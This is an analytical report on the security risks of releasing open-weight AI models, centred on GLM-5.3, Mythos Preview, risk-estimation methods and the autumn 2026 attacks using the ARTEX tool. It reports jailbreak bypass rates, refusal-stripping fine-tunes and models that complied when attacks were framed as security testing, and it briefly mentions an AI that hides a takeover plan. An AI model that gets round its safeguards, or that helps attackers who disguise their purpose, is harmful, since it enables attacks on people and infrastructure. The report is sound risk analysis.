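All these estimates start from a closed model's release, although its developer had it earlier. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies often take months to release a model, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. The real gap between the laboratories is therefore probably larger than the public lag. The public lag is still more useful for containment if outsiders learn of a capability only when the closed model is released.

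A developer can also widen the lag on purpose. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it did not want to publish weights that would push the frontier of hacking ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. The model still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering slowed the spread of hacking ability without stopping it.

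### What open-weight models refuse to do

Open-weight models are further behind on safeguards than on capability. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

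CAISI's results are more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it refused none of ten tasks that required it to develop an exploit step by step. Its refusals seem to depend more on how a request is worded than on what the work could be used for, so it would rarely refuse an attacker who doesn't mention his purpose. In biology, it answered fewer sensitive questions than other Chinese models but many more than American ones.

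The American models in these comparisons had their developers' filters switched on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from the downloaded weights. This seems fair, because an attacker would have the same access to each model. But the results are only a lower bound on what GLM-5.2 will do, since anyone with the weights can remove its remaining refusals.

The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of prompts that reliably bypassed the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unlike Z.ai, xAI and Google can still fix every copy in use.

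### How much time restrictions buy

When a developer keeps a dangerous model closed, defenders have until an open-weight model catches up to prepare. In that time, the developer can let trusted organisations use the model to find and repair weaknesses, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within five months, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that Z.ai had published a model that was similarly good at building exploits and had no meaningful safeguards. Developers could give defenders more time by warning them as soon as a capability appears in internal tests, rather than at launch.

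A cybersecurity column in Lawfare concludes that governments cannot keep dangerous models away from criminals and should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-class model on a desktop computer. The column is probably right about the long run, given how fast costs fall. For now, the largest open models still need more hardware than most desktop computers have, and a delay of even a few months can be enough to repair important software.

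Restricting only the leaders could shorten the followers' lag. If the leaders paused for six months while followers four months behind kept up their pace, the followers would overtake them. But followers that depend on distillation would stall near the leaders' level. Nobody has measured how much followers depend on it, so it is hard to predict how much time a pause would gain.

Restricting some of the followers delays the spread of capabilities only until the next unrestricted one catches up. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, open-weight models would have been about three months further behind, assuming that Amazon's progress did not depend on the Chinese models. To gain more time than that, enforcers would have had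 to restrict Amazon as well.

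## How do risk analysts judge the danger of a release?

The value of a three-month delay depends on how much harm people would do with the model once they could download it. Analysts cannot measure that harm by experiment, because the experiment would require publishing the weights. They split the danger into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates.

### From attempts to harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's models of AI-assisted hacking. The models multiply four factors: the number of groups that would attempt a given kind of attack, how often each would try in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack would do. Analysts estimate the factors once for attackers without AI and once for attackers with it. The difference between the two products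 is the harm that AI adds.

As a hypothetical example, suppose fifty groups each attempt one attack a year, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or about one every twenty years. If a new model raises the chance to 0.4%, the expected number rises to 0.2 a year, or one every five years. If each success kills 1,000 people, the model adds 150 expected deaths a year. The chance of at least one success within ten years rises from 39% to 87%.

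In this example 99.6% of attempts still fail, so an experimenter would have to watch several thousand attempts with the model and several thousand without it to detect the change reliably. The model might also change the other factors. If easier attacks drew in another fifty groups, expected successes would double again to 0.4 a year.

An attack usually has several steps, and it succeeds only if every necessary step does. Analysts therefore multiply the steps' chances of success, estimating each one as if the earlier steps had worked. Better planning alone could account for the rise from 0.1% to 0.4%, if the chance of good planning rose from 20% to 80% and everything afterwards had a 0.5% chance of success in both cases. Even perfect planning advice would then raise the total only to 0.5%.

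This limit matters most in biology. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that language models mainly supply information, while several stages of a biological attack depend on materials and practical skill. They add that attackers can sometimes choose between routes, which makes a stage easier than it would be with only one. If two independent routes each work 10% of the time, there is a 19% chance that at least one works. In hacking, nearly every step happens on a computer, so a model can help throughout.

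### Compared with what?

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) bases a method for judging open models on it. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk and defences, and looks for evidence of what open models add. The analyst then considers how easily defenders could respond and states the remaining assumptions.

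Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these six steps and found that five had left out at least one. Those five studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the danger, though the omissions didn't make them wrong. The researchers found clear added harm from fake sexual images, because people could adapt an open image model to depict a particular person. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find flaws in software, but that was in early 2024, and a finding of this kind goes out of date quickly.

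How dangerous a new open-weight model seems also depends on whether analysts compare it with a search engine, earlier open-weight models or closed models whose safeguards sometimes fail. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. If an attacker can already get such help from a closed model, an open one adds less danger. But a closed model's developer can fix its safeguards, so a comparison made on the day of release may understate the danger the open model adds a year later.

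Developers can also use each other as the baseline. Suppose two companies have equally capable models and each expects the other to publish. Each can then honestly conclude that its own release would add almost no danger, and both may publish a model that neither would have released alone.

Marginal risk is still worth assessing, because withholding a model that adds no danger deprives researchers and hospitals of it without making anyone safer. By late 2026 the idea was part of the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai. Under the framework, only open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones would get the most intensive tests and outside audits. Models that match the closed frontier would get standard tests, and those well below it would get lighter checks.

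Concordia AI and Z.ai add absolute limits, or red lines, and would suspend a release that crossed one. Without these limits, an open-weight model that stayed well behind the frontier would always qualify for light treatment, however dangerous the frontier became. The limits are lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

Their framework leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. The chain of attackers and attempts also doesn't fit that danger well, because loss of control can happen without anyone intending an attack. But lack of evidence is a weak reason to leave it out, because the developer can no longer switch the system off after a release.

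### How small increases compound

Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can build up over successive releases even if each looks acceptable. Suppose ten releases each raise the risk by 20% over the previous level, so that each developer can truthfully report an increase of only 20%. Together, they raise the risk to 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times the starting level. In the invented example, expected successes would rise from 0.05 to 0.31 a year, which is worse than the single release that quadrupled the risk.

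One remedy is to compare the risk after every release with the risk on the same starting date. If regulators allowed the risk to double at most, they would accept the third release, which would bring it to 1.73 times the starting level, and refuse the fourth, which would bring it to 2.07 times. The fourth developer might well complain, since its model would raise the risk by no larger a percentage than each of the three already allowed. A shared limit also favors developers who release first, so someone would have to decide how to divide the permitted increase among them all.

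Risk can also grow more slowly than this. If defenders cut it by 10% after each release, each round would raise it by a net 8%, and ten rounds would slightly more than double it. When several models are similar, those released after the first may also add little risk. Analysts can't tell which of these patterns applies by studying one release at a time, so Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

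### Training a model to do its worst

People who download a model can remove its refusals and also strengthen its harmful abilities. Either change costs a few thousand dollars at most, the computer scientist Stephen Casper explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). He says a search of Hugging Face turns up about 15,000 models that users have altered to stop them refusing requests. As with GLM-5.2, a test of the published version therefore gives only a lower bound on the danger.

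Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous the model could be at worst. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it further in biology and hacking, using the same software OpenAI uses for its own models.

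OpenAI's researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was generally a little better than the other open-weight models. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, found it about as good as o3 on average and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model. In hacking, the extra training barely helped, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

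Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing OpenAI's model might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion helped persuade OpenAI to publish the model.

The comparison may overstate the danger in one way and understate it in another. Only gpt-oss received the extra training, so its lead over the other open-weight models was probably smaller than it looked. But Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and limited data, and a more inventive attacker might have got more out of the model. They also warned that a series of releases could carry open-weight models to a dangerous level even if no single release stood out.

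By the end of 2026 the method is still useful, but its reassuring result doesn't apply to newer models. No model released before 2026 had completed the full attack on AISI's simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. The open-weight Kimi K3 has since done it too. A developer who repeated OpenAI's test on a model this capable could hardly reach the same conclusion about hacking.

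Even the finding about gpt-oss may weaken with time, because a worst-case test measures only what attackers can do with the tools available when it is run. The model's weights stay the same, but attackers will have better software to run it with and cheaper computing. In AISI's tests, models improved by as much as 59% when testers let them process ten times as much text, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

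### Who is the attacker?

A test result also means little unless the testers say which attacker they have in mind. Advice that would make a chemistry student dangerous may be useless to a state laboratory that already knows it. Zhang (2026) proposes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers describe the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

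Zhang wants developers to define this attacker profile before they test. Otherwise they could pick an attacker for whom the model seems harmless after seeing the results. Medical researchers publish their analysis plans before a trial begins for a similar reason.

An experiment in which untrained volunteers use a model for an afternoon would reveal very little about what the model could do for a group like Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that had money, some scientists and years to work. The experiment would be more relevant to a lone attacker acting on impulse.

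Assessing each type of attacker separately can be misleading once a model's weights are public, because attackers can share their work. Concordia AI and Z.ai distinguish four kinds of user, from ordinary people to organisations with resources like a developer's. They point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post the altered version for ordinary users to run. A realistic test of what beginners can do should therefore give them the altered versions that experts are likely to publish.

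Even with a well-chosen profile, failing to find danger does not prove that a system is safe. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal a dangerous system but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

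### Where the numbers come from

SaferAI's project is one of the more thorough attempts to estimate the steps in the chain. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine security experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give separate estimates, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The experts judged how each factor would change if AI could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. For the other eight attacks, Murray and colleagues simulated the experts with language models.

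The analysts combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each factor from the range an expert considered plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible totals. In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time increased the expected harm.

The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no fixed limit. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable AI. The language models tended to predict less harm than the experts, and with more confidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

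Anterola and colleagues then estimated the total in dollars, starting from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that the harm would rise by about $68 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through its developer's service. Nearly three quarters of the increase would come from phishing and other low-skill crime.

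To compare kinds of release, the analysts multiply the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a service open to the public, less for a service limited to trusted customers, and can be more than 1 for open weights. The analysts chose these factors without measurements and call their figures illustrative. They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI instead helped defenders offset all the added harm from low-skill crime, about $18 billion a year would remain, so the claim that the harm exceeds $1 billion is more reliable than the $68 billion estimate. That claim would still need revising if AI also helped defenders against skilled attackers.

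Risk analysts give no total for biology because there is too little evidence. The table shows which inputs they can measure and which they have to judge.

| Input | What analysts can measure | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers and attempts | Known groups, reported crimes, interviews | How many more would try if it were easier |
| Chance of success without AI | Records of common attacks | The chance for attacks that have hardly ever happened |
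| Help from the model | Test scores, trials with and without the model | Whether gains in a test carry over to a real attack |
| Damage from a success | Insurance claims, surveys of victims | Damage from an attack larger than any so far |
| Effect of publishing the weights | Cost of removing safeguards, number of altered copies | How much extra misuse follows |

The middle column is well filled for fraud and ordinary hacking, but most of the answer for mass-casualty attacks comes from the right column. Some evidence about how terrorists use AI comes from interviews described by Homeland Security News Wire, in which 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram told a researcher that it had used leading AI systems to improve its weapons and tactics and to study failed attacks. One former commander said that trial and error can kill, whereas "AI gives you accuracy." None of the known cases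 had reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

Terrorism specialists tend to expect gradual change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many predictions rest on speculative worst cases. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* likewise expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The interviews fit this view, since AI has become a cheap and fairly reliable tool. They show that groups will adopt AI when it helps with what they already do, but they are poor evidence about kinds of attack that no group has yet carried out.

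In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think the main difficulty arises before analysts assign probabilities, because analysts haven't imagined many of the events that would need them. They propose systematically inventing and refining catastrophic scenarios as part of the analysis.

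### Predicting the first attack

Risk analysts can use a pre-mortem, in which participants imagine that a disaster has already happened and work backwards to the decisions that allowed it. In October 2026 Casper and several co-authors published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It describes two hypothetical attacks and makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

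Casper and his co-authors count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds they took from laws on frontier AI. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attackers would probably use either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. A first major attack using a well-protected closed model would be evidence against this prediction. He also thought that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026, a prediction that testers can soon check.

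His remark that "something's eventually going to happen" is different because it gives no date, so a year without an incident could not refute it. He sees credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already, but says it is hard to be more exact.

Clear predictions make it harder for experts to claim afterwards that they expected whatever happened. But a single attack can't show whether a forecast was well founded or lucky, and the first attack will be just one event. Investigators may also struggle to identify the model the attackers used. Attacks with closed models may be easier to recognise because the developer has records to search, which would make open-weight models look safer than they are.

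### Rules for an act that nobody can undo

Someone still has to use these estimates to decide whether to release the model. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should publish an advanced model. One possible rule allows a release if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Another caps the chance of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. The red lines of Concordia AI and Z.ai are closer to a cap, since crossing one suspends the release.

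Suppose a model would save 2,000 lives through better medicine but add a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the expected-harm rule allows the release, but a rule that caps the chance of a million deaths at one in 10,000 forbids it.

Suppose the same model adds no such risk but has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The cap allows the release because the chance is below one in 10,000, but the expected-harm rule forbids it because the expected loss is 80,000 lives. So a cap can be the less cautious rule unless it gets stricter as the catastrophe gets worse.

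The expected-harm rule has a different weakness. If the chance of extinction were one in ten million instead of one in 100,000, the expected loss would be 800 lives and the rule would allow the release. Analysts have no evidence that can distinguish between these two chances for an event that has never happened. A cap also requires an estimate, but analysts only need to judge whether the chance is below a certain level. Regulators could ask the developer to show that it is, though no developer could do so for very low levels.

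Since small chances add up, regulators would also need to cap the total over many releases, not just the chance for each one.

The expected-harm rule can take irreversibility into account if analysts include waiting as an option. Suppose a model would save 200 lives a year for ten years, but there is a 10% chance that publishing it would kill 10,000 people and a 90% chance that it is harmless. Publishing now saves 2,000 lives and causes an expected 1,000 deaths, for a net gain of 1,000 lives. If a year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, the developer could wait and publish only if it is harmless. The expected gain would then be 90% of the 1,800 lives saved over the remaining nine years, or 1,620 lives.

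Waiting is better here because a release can't be undone, and the developer can still publish next year. If the tests would reveal nothing, though, the developer would face the same risk a year later, with 200 fewer lives to save. The case for delay therefore depends on how much the developer can learn from the tests and whether it would withhold the model if the results were bad.

Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend staged release for this reason. Z.ai let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights last. The company could have stopped at any point before that last step, but it went ahead even though the model rivalled Mythos Preview at building exploits.

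Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't depend on their dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed AISI's whole simulated attack within a set computing budget. To avoid reacting to one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single successful run meets this requirement. Kimi K3's one success in ten would be enough, if the testers had used the same budget.

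A developer could respond to such a trigger by monitoring a closed model more closely or offering it to fewer customers. If the developer had planned to publish a model's weights, the main response would be to keep them private.

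## What happened when advanced hacking ability became freely downloadable?

In April 2026, Anthropic kept the weights of Claude Mythos Preview private and offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The aim was for them to find and repair flaws in important software before criminals had anything as good. Less than five months later, anyone could download a model that was about as good at building exploits. Several people had written down their fears beforehand, so the months since then partly test the warning that one release may be enough.

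Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, later collected some of these predictions in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model. Anthropic warned that once such abilities spread, the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the model would give attackers unknown flaws in nearly all software, and expected chaos. None of them gave a figure or a date, so their predictions are hard to test. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made the milder and more useful forecast that wide access would force companies to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

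### What defenders did with the head start

Anthropic committed up to $100 million of free use of the model to Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

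These numbers don't show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws, because the organisations were also spending far more on the search. When the model examined curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI is more confident that the model was ahead in building exploits, and estimated its lead over the trend at about seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

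Fixing the vulnerabilities took longer than finding them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that maintainers, the programmers who look after shared software, had fixed only 75 by 22 May. Several asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. A head start protects users only once they have installed a fix, so Glasswing probably did more for companies with large security teams than for projects that depend on volunteers.

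### How close GLM-5.3 came

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, after holding the weights back for two weeks of safety checks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests, which are the main evidence that the model reached the level of Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Chance could easily produce this difference, which has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. On 100 other tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had failed at all of those tasks.

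Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in presenting an open-weight competitor as dangerous. But Z.ai also advertised the model's hacking ability. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports the company's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview. The two scored about the same on CyberGym, at 84.5% and 83.8%, but this means little because Epoch AI considers that benchmark essentially saturated. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 was clearly behind, with 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%. Both ExploitBench scores are much higher than Anthropic's 12% and 14%, probably because they include credit for partial progress.

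Broader measures also put GLM-5.3 at or somewhat below the level of Mythos Preview. The US government estimates a four-month lag, which would put GLM-5.3 level with models from about April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Barry found a lag of six to seven months, which would put it level with models from the beginning of the year. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once in a test by the security firm Irregular. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but there is less evidence that it was as good at the other skills a break-in requires.

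The downloadable model's safeguards were much weaker. Fasano and colleagues got around them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on the Claude models they tested with safeguards on.

### How long defenders have to patch

When programmers fix open-source software such as the Firefox browser, they often publish the new code before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix, work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Security specialists call the delay between publication and update the patch gap. It used to matter less because few attackers had the skill and time to exploit it.

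Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could write such exploits by itself. They imitated an unsophisticated attacker who had only the information public when each Firefox version came out. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Computing cost about $1,000 per version.

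Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. The six successes are less independent than they look, because all the attacks on the most recent versions relied on the same additional, unpublished flaw. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, repaired it on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Similar attacks on Chrome failed, despite about $100,000 in computing costs. Anthropic's researchers got a smaller version of the model to build a Chrome exploit from two publicly known flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. They may have succeeded because they chose the flaws themselves.

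Both browsers now release weekly updates. If a repair becomes public the day after an update, users wait six days for the next one, and an attacker who needs two days to build an exploit has four days to use it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, which would close most of the gap for open-source projects. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

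The patch gap also makes Glasswing's benefits less certain, because every published patch protected the people who installed it but gave attackers a hint about how to attack unpatched systems.

### Black October

Between 16 and 23 October, five serious security problems became public, and people online began to call the month "Black October". The most alarming was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that around 70% of websites reportedly use. In theory, an attacker could use them to take control of a web server remotely.

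Defenders found these flaws without using open-weight models. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that the AI firm Calif used OpenAI's frontier models and Google's security company Wiz used its own. Researchers had suspected such a weakness since 2004 but had never managed to build a working attack. Details leaked before the PHP Foundation had a fix ready, and volunteers had to do much of the repair in a hurry. Cloudflare's chief executive said that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

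Far fewer attacks seem to have succeeded. An exploit for PHP2Shell has to be adapted to each target, and Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that Wiz had seen no complete successes in its own data. In one confirmed campaign, attackers took control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. When Hacktron tested how quickly models could adapt the exploit to a new target, frontier models took hours and the open models it tried failed.

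The other disclosures were also less destructive than the name suggests. Nobody had publicly reported an attack through the newest flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, or confirmed misuse of the compromised keys from eMudhra, which issues website certificates. But attackers did exploit flaws in the Plex media server, for which a fix had been available since early August. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* notes that the number of known flaws can rise without an equal rise in successful attacks.

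Black October was therefore mostly a wave of discoveries by defenders, who then had to hurry to repair what they had found. But one of the decoy systems Amazon runs to observe attackers recorded an attempt to use PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before its public disclosure. Amazon did not know how the attacker had learned the details so early.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks with autonomous hacking tools. Some of these attacks had disabled services or breached systems. The rise coincided with the arrival of free tools for autonomous security testing, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC gave no total to compare with the previous year, when it received 1,831 reports of attacks and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant,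 according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. That year, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with a flaw in a public-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote service.

The best evidence about the attackers' tools comes from the FBI, which warned on 13 November about ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Its author published it in July for authorised security testing, and criminals and spies were using it by August. ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so each user connects one. Some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The author withdrew the program on 8 October, but copies and modified versions kept spreading.

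Early reports sometimes exaggerated the damage. In October, attackers reached customers of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise, and the FBI counted more than 2,250 customer environments they had accessed. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes these as attempts and says the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 actual compromises. The confirmed harm is still considerable. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of attacking more than 90 organisations and stealing about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

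On 5 December, the FBI issued another warning about AI-assisted campaigns that had targeted critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* links the warning's timing to recent breaches of an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Agriculture Department. Officials increasingly suspect that hackers affiliated with China used ARTEX in these breaches, though US agencies have not publicly confirmed this and China rejects the allegations.

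### Which attacks involved open-weight models?

The FBI examined ARTEX systems that attackers controlled and found that Chinese models were the most common and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI's explanation is that these models are capable and cheap and did not visibly refuse when users presented the work as security testing. This is the clearest link between open-weight model families and real attacks, but it does not show that attackers downloaded the weights, since they could have used the models through an online service.

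Many attackers did use such services. The NCSC says that attackers combine hacking tools with either cheap open models or access from illegal resellers (Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*). Amazon observed a large operation that stole customers' keys to AI services and used them to pay for the AI that searched for more keys (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). An attacker who broke into three South Korean banks used ARTEX together with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's closed models.

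| Event | Known link to open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | None; defenders used closed models |
| Takeover of 24 firewalls through those flaws | Signs of AI-assisted tools, model unknown |
| Break-ins with ARTEX | Mostly Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's; some use of closed models |
| Rise in UK attacks | Cheap open models or resold access, in unknown proportions |
| Break-ins at three South Korean banks | None known; the attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code |
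| Breaches of US government systems | ARTEX suspected, model unknown |

None of these attacks has been publicly linked to GLM-5.3, and most did not need its special skill. UA.News reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers it observed were finding weak passwords, exposed systems and other neglected problems much faster than before. They were not using new flaws, or even known flaws that organisations had failed to repair. Criminals had begun using ARTEX by the month GLM-5.3 came out, and the cheaper models were good enough for this work. The rise in attacks would probably have happened even if Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3's weights private.

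Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* came closer to predicting this than most of the warnings in April. He argued that the practical difficulty of running capable agents without anyone watching had held attackers back, and that GLM-5.2 had removed that difficulty. He also expected criminals to sell access to open-weight models, while defenders outside Glasswing could not use the best closed model.

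### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before 30 October, Lambert argued that the fears of April had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have sped up an existing trend without creating a new kind of danger.

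Black October made Lambert less comfortable with this claim. In his reply to critics on 30 October, he largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it and was no expert on security. He admitted that he should have defined "fine", which understates the trouble for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. He now said that technology companies were having to work much harder to protect people, but that public infrastructure was not failing. He also thinks that open models help to balance attack and defence. For example, Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's models to win a three-month contest in finding flaws.

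The weak point in his argument is that defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for over four months when GLM-5.3 came out. An open release in April would have given attackers the same model on the same day as everyone else, before the participants in Glasswing had found their 10,000 vulnerabilities. The PHP flaws were also undiscovered then, although nobody knows whether Mythos Preview could have found them. A quiet September after a long head start is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened without one.

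How much this matters depends on how many repairs had reached users by August. The 75 fixes by late May suggest that the early benefit was small, but there is no comparable figure for August. Lambert can also point out that attackers with access to GLM-5.3 still mostly relied on cheaper models and weak passwords. This supports him better than the absence of a disaster does, because it suggests that a shortage of advanced exploits was not holding ordinary criminals back. But spies and the most skilled gangs have more use for such exploits, and their successes may take months to come to light. An open-weight Mythos in April probably would not have caused a collapse, but it could have done much more harm than people saw in the autumn.

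### How far the lesson extends

The episode is fairly good evidence that a release of strong hacking ability doesn't always lead quickly to collapse. Nobody could withdraw GLM-5.3, but defenders could still repair software and close stolen accounts. However, the evidence covers little more than three months and a model that only partly matched Mythos Preview.

The hacking case is much weaker evidence about other dangers. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes threats that people can safely wait to see before responding from those they cannot. Criminal hacking may cost billions of dollars, but the victims notice and can respond. A superintelligent AI that planned to take over would try to hide its plan until it was ready. An engineered disease would be visible, but human bodies can't be patched every week as software can.

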